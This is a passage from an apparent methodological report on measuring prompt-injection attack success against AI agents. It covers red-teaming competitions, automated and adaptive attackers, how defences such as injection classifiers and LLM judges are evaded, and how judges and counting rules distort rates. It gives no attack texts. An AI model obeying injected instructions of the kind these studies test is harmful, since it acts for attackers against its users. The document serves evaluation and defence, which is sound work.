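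To build the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, the organisers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter automated judge and sampled up to five for each combination of model and scenario. This gave 4,700 attacks, or about 107 per scenario. They ran these against 19 models, including two that nobody had attacked in the competition. A single attempt succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts were enough in nearly all scenarios for most models. These rates are far above the competition's 3.4% mainly because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked against some model.

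A pool of 107 attacks may contain far fewer distinct ideas. With small changes, one template worked in 58% of the scenarios against Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% against Llama 3.3 70B. A model that learns to resist such a template becomes safer against many stored attacks, so its benchmark score can improve faster than its resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

### Opus 4.5 and the shape of the curve

For its November 2025 tests, Anthropic used a subset of the ART attacks that had worked against an unusually large number of models. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribed the chart from the launch announcement. The last column below shows the success rate that ten attempts would reach if every attempt in every scenario had the same chance of success.

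| Model, thinking on | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Equal chances, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 38% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% | 53% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% | 74% |

If every attempt had the same chance of success, a hundred attempts would include a success at least 99% of the time against each of the five models. The measured rate for Opus 4.5 was 63.0%, so attacks must have worked much more often in some scenarios than in others.

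A simple model fits the Opus 4.5 figures almost exactly. It assumes that the stored attacks never work in 37% of scenarios and that each has a 7.5% chance of working in the other 63%. The average success rate would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34.0% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. If the model is roughly right, the success rate had levelled off by the hundredth attempt, and more attacks of the same kind would have added little. Three data points are too few to establish that, however, and the model fits the other four systems less well. For those, it overestimates attack success at ten attempts by about 4 to 11 points, probably because their vulnerable scenarios varied more in difficulty.

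The relative gap between the models also narrowed with more attempts. GPT-5.1's attack success rate was 2.7 times that of Opus 4.5 for a single attempt and 1.4 times for a hundred.

Anthropic ran the benchmark with indirect attacks alone and again with direct attacks included, which raised success rates for every model. The launch chart's title, "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", could describe either version, so the 63.0% rate may include direct attacks.

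Anthropic still reported ART results in its May 2026 card but retired the benchmark soon afterwards, in the card for Claude Sonnet 5. It explained that its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases, so ART was of little use for comparing them with each other or with other developers' models.

### The indirect prompt injection competition

Gray Swan's next competition allowed only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts, excluding duplicates, by 464 participants against 13 models. The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with tools such as email and shopping, 15 in coding and eight in computer use. The main results cover 37 scenarios because four were used only in a pilot round.

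To count as a success, an attack normally had to make the agent take the harmful action and leave no sign of this in the agent's final answer to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the answer. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

The second condition lowered the rates considerably, and by different amounts for different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on its answer, for a published rate of 8.5%. Only 23.7% of Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed that check, so its published rate of 0.5% means it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini's published rate was 17 times that of Opus 4.5, but would have been only about eight times as high if the action alone had counted.

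The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack privately, read the response, and request a judgment only when they thought the attack had worked. They requested 67,634 judgments, and 8,648 attacks passed, which is 12.8% of judged attacks but 3.2% of all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues use all attempts as the denominator, so a successful attack that a participant didn't submit counts as a failure.

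In the main rounds, participants broke all 37 scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 of 37 (35.1%) against Opus 4.5. The two models' per-scenario rates therefore differ by less than threefold, although their per-attempt rates differ 17-fold. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 324 per scenario. If those attempts had been spread evenly and each had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios. Participants broke fewer than half that many, perhaps because many scenarios were very hard, or because people concentrated on the ones where they were making progress. Participants chose their own targets, so the totals can't separate these explanations.

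The same freedom makes the published error margins too small. Dziemian and colleagues report a 4.82% success rate for tool use, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow is justified only if the attempts are roughly independent, but the 50 most active participants produced about 88% of the activity, and all the tool-use attempts fell in 18 scenarios. Different participants or scenarios could easily have changed the rate by much more than 0.14 percentage points.

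Participants knew more than most real attackers would, because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That seems too strong, because a more skilled group might have succeeded more often, and an attacker who doesn't care about concealment would have an easier task.

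### What happens when attacks move between models

The organisers sampled 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them against the original 13 models and two others. They left out the computer-use attacks for four models that can't process images. Success rates ranged from 2.5% against Opus 4.5 to 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba.

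Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate in the competition, but on the fixed set its rate of 45% was below those of Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). The order can change because people in the competition searched for attacks that worked on the model they were targeting. The fixed set used the same attacks on every model, and people had developed most of them against some other model.

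Success rates depended heavily on which model an attack had originally worked on. The set included 344 attacks that had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5. Those 44 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, while none of the 276 attacks from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A set made up mostly of attacks on weaker models will therefore make a strong model look very safe. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5. Attacks that had worked on Claude models worked again at least half the time, so at least 22 of those successes, or about a third, came from the 44 attacks that had originally worked on Opus 4.5, which made up less than 2% of the set.

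Those repeat runs also show how much a stored attack's success depends on chance. Every attack in the set had worked once on its source model, yet many failed when rerun on the same model. Dziemian and colleagues could run each attack only once per model, and they recommend several runs for more stable results.

### The 28-scenario benchmark

Anthropic replaced ART with a benchmark that builds on this second competition. Gray Swan, the British and American government institutes and several AI companies created 28 new scenarios, and participants again searched for attacks that worked in them. The organisers removed duplicates and selected 1,130 attacks that worked across many of the models. That is about 40 per scenario, which is too few to estimate how often at least one of 100 different attacks would succeed. The published results stop at 15 attempts.

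The July card for Opus 5 and a report by The Decoder give these rates for 15 attempts, all with extended thinking:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, 0.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt against Sol had the same chance of success in every scenario, at least one of 15 attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time, almost twice the measured 20.0%. Successful attacks on Sol were evidently concentrated in certain scenarios.

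The lowest rates depend on very few successes. The 2.0% for Opus 5 must be an average of probabilities rather than a share of broken scenarios, because one scenario in 28 is already 3.6%. If each attack ran once, Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2% means that two of the 1,130 attacks worked against it, compared with about six against Opus 4.8 and 35 against Sol. With 40 attacks in each pool, two successes would give a 15-attempt rate of about 2.2% if both were in the same scenario and 2.7% if they were in different ones.

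The difference between two and six successes is weak evidence that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8. The gap between Opus 5 and Sol is much more convincing, although it also comes from a limited number of scenarios. Sol's 20.0% means that attacks worked in at least six scenarios, compared with one or two for Opus 5.

Selecting attacks that transfer well makes the test harder than a random sample of successful attacks would, and it reduces the advantage that strong models get from attacks developed on weak ones. But it also leaves out attacks that exploit a weakness peculiar to one model, so the benchmark is unlikely to reveal any such weakness in Opus 5 or Sol. Models that participants attacked in the competition are at a disadvantage, because the pool contains attacks developed on them. Anthropic therefore warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable.

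Anthropic also tested its own models without additional safeguards, while the other developers' models ran through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would have lowered the attack success rates for the competing models, so the gap between the models themselves may be larger than the published one. The benchmark doesn't compare the models with each developer's safeguards on, which is the comparison a customer choosing between products needs.

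### LLMail-Inject and the number of tries before success

Microsoft and several partners ran a competition that measured attackers' persistence more directly. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a simulated email assistant that participants attacked by sending it an email. In the first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions. To succeed, an email had to reach the assistant, get past any defence and make the assistant send a message with the right address and content. Unlike participants in Gray Swan's competitions, the teams knew which defence they faced.

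The first phase had 40 levels, one for each combination of four email-reading tasks, two models and five defences. Fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that the success rate is a poor guide to how hard a level was, because teams often worked on one level for a long time and then reused the solution elsewhere. Levels where many teams did their early experiments would therefore have lower success rates than levels they reached with a finished attack.

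They also measured the team success rate, which is the share of teams attempting a level that eventually solved it, and the number of submissions a team made before its first success. The team success rate works like a per-scenario rate in which each team is a separate campaign, and a team counts once however many emails it sent.

The table compares three defences that try to detect injections. The text classifier is a smaller model trained to recognise injections from their wording. TaskTracker looks for changes in a language model's internal activity after it reads the emails. The LLM judge is a language model that the organisers instructed to flag injections. Team success rates are for GPT-4o-mini on the level where attackers had to steal a figure from another email. The submission counts are averages across all levels.

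| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 |

Both measures rank the defences in the same order. Moving from the text classifier to the LLM judge roughly halved the share of teams that succeeded, and those that did succeed needed almost six times as many attempts. Two defences could let through the same share of teams but take very different numbers of attempts to beat, which matters if an attacker has limited time or risks detection with each try.

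The number of submissions varied widely between teams, with a standard deviation of 426 for the text classifier and 948 for the LLM judge. The average for the text classifier was 89. Since a count can't fall below zero, a standard deviation almost five times the average means that a few very long campaigns pulled the average up. The typical successful team probably needed far fewer than 89 submissions to beat the text classifier, so a median would have been more informative.

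The averages also exclude teams that never succeeded. Suppose three teams each succeed after 500 failures and seven others give up after 1,000. The average number of failures before a first success is 500, but the ten teams together made about 2,800 submissions per success. This bias is likely to be greatest for the strongest defences, because more teams give up against them, so the averages may understate the LLM judge's advantage.

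Analysts can include the unsuccessful teams with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. For each submission number, they calculate the share of teams still trying that succeed on that submission, then combine these shares into a curve. The curve estimates the probability of success within k attempts for people who learn as they go, which random draws from a stored pool can't measure. The estimate would still be too high if teams tended to give up when they saw no way forward.

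In the first phase, combining all the defences reduced the team success rate on the same GPT-4o-mini level to 16.6%. The organisers strengthened the defences for a second phase in March and April 2025, and no team beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini.

### What a fixed set misses

The two phases of LLMail-Inject also show how quickly a stored attack set can become outdated. The organisers tested the original text classifier on emails that had made the assistant call its email tool, and it caught 60.4% of those from the first phase but 42.5% of those from the second. Attackers in the second phase had faced stronger defences and a filter that blocked close copies of earlier attacks. But the original TaskTracker's detection rate rose from 76.1% to 89.6%, so the new attacks weren't harder for every defence to detect.

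Older fixed sets had made some models look much safer than they were. Attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, less than 5% of the time on earlier benchmarks with a limited range of template attacks, but 32% of the time with the LLMail-Inject attacks. For GPT-5, the rate rose from at most 0.2% on earlier agent benchmarks to 22.8% with the LLMail-Inject attacks. These attacks had not been adapted to either model, so the higher rates came from better stored attacks.

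Attackers can raise their success rate further by adapting to a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attacks can defeat many defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite it as showing that adaptive attacks easily bypass defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. The results for Opus 5 fit this pattern. Almost none of the 1,130 stored attacks worked against the model in July, but in Anthropic's September tests, a coding attacker that Gray Swan had trained for longer succeeded in most of its attempts. The July test did not reveal this weakness, though the two tests used different scenarios, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

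With a fixed attack set, increasing k stops raising the measured success rate once the attacker has tried every attack in the pool, even though a human attacker could write a new one. A fixed set therefore gives better evidence that an agent is vulnerable than that it is safe.

Developers may also have seen some of the attacks. After the indirect injection competition, Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open ones to help the company make its models more robust. Training on those attacks could protect users against similar ones, but it would also lower the model's attack success rate on any benchmark that includes them, even if the model had not become equally resistant to new attacks. Gray Swan keeps most of the attack texts private and plans to run new competitions every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. That should keep the attacks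 current, but rates from different competitions will be comparable only if testers run some of the same models in each.

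## How counting rules change the result: automated-attack studies and developers' reports

Testers who attack the same model can report very different attack success rates because they calculate the percentage from their runs differently. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that readers can compare two rates only if both accurately estimate the same quantity. In their medical analogy, 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years, and 40% of patients on the old drug survive for three. These numbers don't show which drug is better, and adding more patients wouldn't help.

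The meaning of an attack success rate depends on which behaviour counts as harmful, which goals the test covers, what the attacker may do, and how testers combine several attempts at one goal into a single result. Recent studies of automated attacks differ on all of these.

### Single tries and the best of many

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 chat model counted successes differently for each. The methods had success rates of 89% and 31%, but the first sampled 392 answers to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one for judgment, while the second sampled only one. If a model complies with a request only 1% of the time, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 answers will comply. The comparison therefore can't show which method is more effective.

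According to the same study, some settings for the randomness of word choice make models more vulnerable. The experiment with 49 answers per request, described in the section on arithmetic, tested this claim and showed that most of the apparent vulnerability came from giving varied answers many chances to succeed.

Repeating a plain request many times can work about as well as a jailbreak. A large evaluation gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request but gave the unmodified requests only one. Those single tries succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the same 160 unmodified requests 50 tries each at high randomness, the success rate was 83%. The best jailbreak in the original evaluation reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but many of the jailbreaks probably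 did no better than repeating the unmodified request.

Papers sometimes use the same name for different counting rules. Some use "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one attack achieves, and others use it for the success rate of the single best attack across all goals. In setting Y from the arithmetic section, one of ten attempts succeeded in each of eight scenarios out of ten, so 80% of scenarios had a success. If each success came from a different injection, the best single injection would have a success rate of only 10%.

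### Budgets and stopping rules

In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) present an automated attacker that stops at the first success in each scenario. They report only the share of scenarios it breaks within k attempts, a rate that early stopping doesn't change. In one setting, AutoPI broke about 406 of 946 AgentDojo scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model from Alibaba, in 305,400 runs. Dividing successes by runs gives 0.13%, which is of little use for judging the model. If every unbroken scenario used its full budget of 529 attempts, about 94% of the runs took place in scenarios where the attack never worked.

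The type of budget can also change which attacker looks stronger. PIMiner, a rival tool that builds a library of strategies before the test, broke 31.9% of scenarios on its first attempt, while AutoPI broke 10.4%. But a PIMiner attempt needs about 24 times as much computing. Damianakis and Psounis therefore set the budgets by computing use, which allowed PIMiner 32 attempts per scenario and AutoPI up to 601. AutoPI's strongest setting then reached 68.2%, ahead of PIMiner's 57.3%. Equal computing makes sense for a developer paying for tests, but the number of attempts matters more for an attacker who risks detection with every failure.

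Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI's success rate against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much harder target, was 20% to 50% higher than those of rival attackers. AutoPI broke six scenarios and its rivals broke four or five, so the claim depends on a difference of one or two scenarios.

In the Google DeepMind study *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) count the attempts of a whole group. For each scenario, 16 AI agents share notes and get up to 20 tries each, or 320 in total. The search ends when any agent succeeds. The study reports resistance rates, which the table converts into the share of 100 scenarios broken by the strongest attacker, a swarm running on Gemini 4 Argon.

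| Target model | Broken within 150 attempts | Broken within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |

At 150 attempts, the swarm broke five times as many scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash as against Gemini 4 Argon, but at 320 attempts it broke only 2.6 times as many.

Letting the attacker reuse strategies from earlier scenarios also greatly raised the success rate. Without a library of past strategies, the same swarm broke 65% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 attempts. With the same target and number of attempts, it broke 95% when it could save each successful strategy for later scenarios.

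### Which scenarios stay in the test

In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) attacked eight models in 215 scenarios involving workplace software such as email and customer databases. The attacker, Claude Haiku 4.5, had five attempts per scenario and could revise its injection after each failure. Its success rate ranged from 32.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. About 65% of the successful attacks worked on the first attempt, so allowing only one attempt would have cut the overall success rate by roughly a third.

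Dingeto and Leeney call these absolute rates an upper bound on what a random sample of scenarios would show. They began with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only those in which an attack on Haiku had at least partly succeeded while they were writing the benchmark. The rates therefore don't estimate how often workplace agents in general would fail. In the final test, attacks succeeded against Haiku in 79.5% of the remaining scenarios, or about 171. If Haiku had resisted in every discarded scenario, the attack success rate over all 1,731 would have been 9.9%.

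Dingeto and Leeney put more weight on the ranking of the models, but selection can distort that too. Suppose two models are each vulnerable in half of all candidate scenarios, independently of each other. Keeping only the scenarios that break one model gives that model a rate of 100%, while the other stays at 50%. So Haiku probably looks worse relative to Sonnet than it would on unfiltered scenarios. Selection can't explain the whole ranking, though, because Gemini 3 Flash, whose failures weren't used to choose the scenarios, had a slightly higher rate than Haiku.

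Even with a fixed list of scenarios, the denominator can vary. In Dingeto and Leeney's study, the attacker failed to produce a valid injection in up to 14 scenarios per model. They write in one place that they excluded these cases and in another that they counted them as failed attacks. With 150 broken scenarios and 14 such cases, the rate would be 74.6% if the cases were excluded and 69.8% if they were counted as failures. DUMA-Bench's 35 tasks, each run five times on each of 14 models, would give a denominator of 2,450 runs in each setting, but the main comparison has 1,960, which corresponds to 28 tasks.

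### What counts as a success

In the swarm study, Kurakin and colleagues score only the model's first turn after it reads the injection. The attack succeeds if the model calls a chosen tool in that turn with almost exactly the right inputs. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record a health reading. The attacker's goal is harmless by design, so a model can't pass by recognising that an action is dangerous. It has to ignore instructions that don't come from its user.

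This rule makes the test fast and precise, but it doesn't measure whether a complete attack would work. An agent counts as hijacked even if it warns the user after making the call, and obeying the injection two turns later is scored as resistance. Models may also follow a harmless instruction more readily than one to steal or delete data, in which case tests with harmful goals would give lower attack success rates for the same models.

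AgentRedBench counts partial successes, in which the attack had some effect but missed part of its goal. A follow-up test used scenarios that each model had already failed, with three attempts and no protective filter. Attacks succeeded at least partly in 87.1% of these scenarios against Haiku and 85.7% against GPT-5.4-mini, a gap of 1.4 percentage points. When only full successes count, the rates are 75.5% and 61.7%, and the gap grows to 13.8 points.

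When a scenario has several conditions, the result depends on whether the agent or the attacker must meet all of them. In DUMA-Bench, Aleksandrov and colleagues require the agent to satisfy every security condition. An agent that correctly refuses an unauthorised refund but reveals the customer's details therefore fails. In scenarios from the indirect prompt injection competition, Damianakis and Psounis require the attacker to meet every condition. If an attack has a 20% chance of causing each of two harms, independently, it succeeds 36% of the time when either harm is enough, but only 4% of the time when both are required.

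In DUMA-Bench's marketing tasks, the per-attempt attack success rate rose from 2.2% when the agent worked alone to 61.5% when a simulated user took part. The user could steer the conversation and change the environment, and the interaction lasted several turns, so Aleksandrov and colleagues don't attribute the increase to any one of these changes. They publish both the per-attempt rate and pass^k, the chance that the agent stays safe in all k runs, so readers can check whether the same tasks fail repeatedly.

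### Errors by the judge

Whatever the rule for success, a program or a language model has to apply it, and either can make mistakes. Let α be the true per-attempt success rate. If the judge recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly reports success in a share f of failed attempts, the expected measured rate is

tα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues show that judge errors can produce different measured success rates for two equally vulnerable models. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against both models, and the judge is right about 80% of the attempts on each. The measured rate is 60% for the first model, where the judge has t = 90% and f = 30%, but 46% for the second, where it has t = 76% and f = 16%. The rates differ despite equal overall accuracy because false successes raise the measured rate and missed ones lower it.

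Changing the judge can even reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet under a judge based on ChatGPT.

False successes distort the per-scenario rate far more, because a single one marks a safe scenario as broken. If each attempt in a safe scenario has an independent probability f of being wrongly judged a success, the probability of at least one false success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^n. The table gives the expected share of safe scenarios that a judge would mark as broken.

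| False successes per attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 86.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 18.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

A judge that wrongly reports success in 1% of attempts adds one percentage point to the per-attempt rate of a perfectly safe agent, but after 200 attempts per scenario it would mark about 87% of the scenarios as broken. To keep that share below 5%, the judge could wrongly report success in no more than about one in 3,900 attempts.

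Real errors may not be independent. A faulty program might be wrong every time in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the others, which would raise both rates by one percentage point. Some published results also rule out a high error rate. In Anthropic's May coding test, none of the 8,000 attempts against Mythos Preview with thinking on succeeded. A judge with a 1% error rate would have reported about 80 successes, so Anthropic's judge must have had a much lower error rate, at least on that model's runs.

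Missed successes tend to lower the per-attempt rate more than the per-scenario rate. If a judge misses one success in ten, the per-attempt rate falls by a tenth. But a scenario with five successes still counts as broken unless the judge misses all five, which would happen about once in 100,000 cases if the errors were independent.

This difference matters for AgentRedBench, where Haiku was also the judge. Dingeto and Leeney had GPT-5.4 judge 178 attempts again, and in 92.1% of them the two models agreed on whether harm had occurred. GPT-5.4 reported harm in 11 of the 14 disagreements, and Haiku did in the other three. Dingeto and Leeney conclude that Haiku's verdicts didn't inflate the reported rates.

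That conclusion is sound for a per-attempt rate but less certain for a five-attempt rate. The attacker can try again after a missed success, but a single false success is enough to count the scenario as broken. The published agreement statistics imply that GPT-5.4 judged about half of the 178 attempts harmless, so three false successes would be an error rate of 3% to 4%. Over five attempts, that rate would wrongly mark about one in six safe scenarios as broken. Three cases are too few to establish the rate, and GPT-5.4 may have been wrong about them.

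Testers can remove most false successes with little work by having a person check one recorded success in each broken scenario, then the next one if the first is false. In a test with 40 scenarios, this would usually mean reading a few dozen runs instead of 8,000. An attacker that stops at the first reported success has to resume searching if that success is false.

### Many successes, few weaknesses

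Even if a judge makes no errors, the successes can reveal very little, because many of them may exploit the same weakness. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *PIPETTE* whether an attack tool that succeeds more often also provides better training material for a defence. They ran two tools, RL-Hammer and the attacker introduced in *PISmith* (2026), on 560 practice tasks. They then used each tool's successful attacks to train agents to resist injections, through reinforcement learning or imitation of correct behaviour. Finally, they tested the trained agents on 40 other tasks with three attacks not used in training, and reported the worst of the three results.

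| Model and training method | Successful attacks, PISmith / RL-Hammer | Hijacked after PISmith training | Hijacked after RL-Hammer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 7,132 / 4,282 | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 7,132 / 4,282 | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,783 / 1,671 | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 1,783 / 1,671 | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

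The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four tests, but the collections differed greatly in size only for Qwen3-4B, where each tool did better once. For Llama-8B, they were almost the same size, and the results differed by one or two tasks.

The one large gap, 19 hijacked tasks for the PISmith-trained agent against 11 for the other, is suggestive. If the 19 tasks include all 11, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If the two sets don't overlap, it would arise about 20% of the time. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard for the agents. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, He and colleagues chose them because simple attacks on those tasks had already worked against the untrained Qwen3-4B.

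Even so, these results are good evidence that more successes don't guarantee a better defence. A per-scenario rate wouldn't have solved the problem. PISmith broke 68.75% of the practice tasks against Qwen3-4B at least once, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39%. One trick can break hundreds of scenarios, and each counts towards the per-scenario rate as if it were a new finding.

He and colleagues suspect that RL-Hammer and PISmith kept reusing a few tricks in new wording. To check, they extracted the recurring techniques from each tool's attacks and had a language model grade, from 0 to 1, how fully those techniques explained a separate set of attacks. Against Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early. A version they rewarded for finding new techniques reached about 0.60. They didn't check the grader against human judgment, and they don't claim that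 lack of variety was the only cause of the weaker defences.

AutoPI's results show more clearly that an attacker can break more scenarios while using fewer techniques. Damianakis and Psounis sorted successful attacks into 34 techniques. With the same 529 attempts per scenario, one AutoPI setting broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 techniques, while another broke 42.9% using 31. A rival attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke 87.4% using 21 techniques, but more than 99% of its successes included the same one. If a developer fixed the weakness that technique exploits, this attacker's success rate might fall sharply while many other weaknesses remained.

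A broad search can also miss a weakness that a narrow one finds. Damianakis and Psounis report that Google's adaptive attacker broke 40% of tool-use scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 attempts, but 64% when Google restricted it to one family of techniques. Restricting a perfect search could never raise its success rate, so the 40% partly reflects the limits of the search.

### What developers publish

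Anthropic is still unusual in reporting both per-attempt and per-scenario rates from the same runs. The swarm study shows how success against Google's models grows with more attempts, but it gives only per-scenario rates.

| Detail | Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 | Google DeepMind's swarm study |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Attempts and scenarios | Scenarios, as the share resisted |
| Attempt budget | 10 in the browser, 200 in coding and computer use | 150 and 320 |
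| Attacker | Shade and professional red-teamers | Groups of cooperating AI agents |
| Surface | Coding, computer use and browser | Simulated tools, one model turn |
| Attacker's goal | Harmful | Unrelated to the task, usually harmless |
| Safeguards | Results with and without | Off in the main tests |

In July, attackers broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios (32.5%) against Opus 5 with thinking on and no safeguards, and the swarm broke 34% of its scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon. These similar rates are very little evidence that the two companies' models are equally safe, because the tests differ in almost every row of the table. Anthropic's stronger coding attacker later broke all 40 scenarios against Opus 5, and weaker versions of the swarm broke almost none against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts.

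Results from a single developer can also be hard to compare. Google's own adaptive attacker broke 40% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 attempts, while the swarm broke 66% within the same number. In a small test with Google's external defences on, Kurakin and colleagues' attacker broke six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts. In the main test, the swarm broke 97 of 100 against the same model, but with a stronger attacker, different scenarios and six times as many attempts. The defences may account for much of the difference, but their effect can't be separated from that of the other changes.

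OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. According to *PISmith*, OpenAI reports several-fold fewer failures than with the previous model on its hardest test of direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes to the model instead of hiding text in something it reads. This relative improvement doesn't show how much protection the model gained against an attacker with many tries unless the starting failure rate and the number of attempts allowed are also given.

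Meta has published Prompt Siren, a toolkit that outsiders can use to run their own tests. Kurakin and colleagues describe its attacker as the only adaptive one that is both open-source and reproducible. In their test with Google's defences on, the attacker succeeded in two of 80 scenarios. A shared tool makes results easier to repeat, but tests with such a weak attacker can't show much about how a model would withstand a strong one.

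The public competitions offer a partial common standard. Damianakis and Psounis note that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use the indirect prompt injection benchmark in their reports, and that Anthropic and Google replay fixed attacks from it. But Kurakin and colleagues report success rates below 1% for recent Gemini models and some Claude models, which makes the best models hard to tell apart.

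### What a rate needs to be comparable

To compare two published rates, a reader needs these details for both:

- The numerator and denominator as counts, with the unit and the treatment of failed or missing runs.
- The number of attempts per scenario, whether the attacker stops after a success, and whether it repeats one injection or tries new ones.
- How testers chose the scenarios, including any they discarded because attacks failed or because the attacker had practised on them.
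- The attacker's training, the feedback it receives, and whether it can reuse lessons from earlier scenarios.
- The exact rule for success, including partial results, hidden actions and how much of the agent's run counts.
- The judge's rates of false and missed successes, measured separately for each target model.
- The model version, surface, thinking setting and safeguards, plus the share of requests that another model answered.
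- The number of distinct techniques among the successes, with the method for sorting them.

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that it is often impossible to correct a mismatch afterwards unless testers keep very detailed records. Testers could solve much of this problem by publishing a simple log that, for each attempt, lists the scenario, the attempt number, an anonymous label for the injection and the judge's verdict, without revealing any attack text. The log for Anthropic's coding test would need 8,000 rows per model and setting. Anyone could use it to calculate the per-attempt and per-scenario rates, the repeat rate, and the success curve for any smaller number of attempts.

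## What each rate says about risk in deployed agents

A company that runs an AI agent wants to know how often attackers will hijack the agent and how much harm they will do. The most useful published rate depends on how the attack reaches the agent and how many tries the attacker gets.

### Matching the rate to the threat

If an attacker plants one injection on a public web page, the expected number of hijacks is the number of agents that open the page times the per-attempt rate. With 20,000 agents and a rate of 0.5%, the expected number is 100. This calculation assumes that the agents' tasks resemble the tested scenarios and that the injection works about as well as the average one in the test.

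An attacker who wants one company's data might send its email agent one message after another. The relevant measure is then the per-scenario rate at the number of attempts the attacker can make. A rate measured at 200 attempts overstates the danger from someone who can send five emails and understates it for someone who can send a thousand.

An operator with a single workflow, such as an agent that copies invoices into an accounting system, needs the attack success rate for that workflow. In Anthropic's July computer-use test of Opus 5 with thinking on and no safeguards, every successful attack came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. In each of the other 13, all 200 attempts failed, so the true rate in each is probably below 1.5%. The published overall rates, 0.54% of attempts and 7.1% of scenarios, don't describe the risk in any one scenario.

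Two hypothetical systems, both with a per-attempt rate of 1%, make the differences clearer. In the uniform system, every attempt in every scenario has a 1% chance of success. In the concentrated system, each attempt has a 50% chance of success in 2% of scenarios and no chance in the rest.

| Threat | Uniform system | Concentrated system |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, each in a random scenario | about 10 hijacks | about 10 hijacks |
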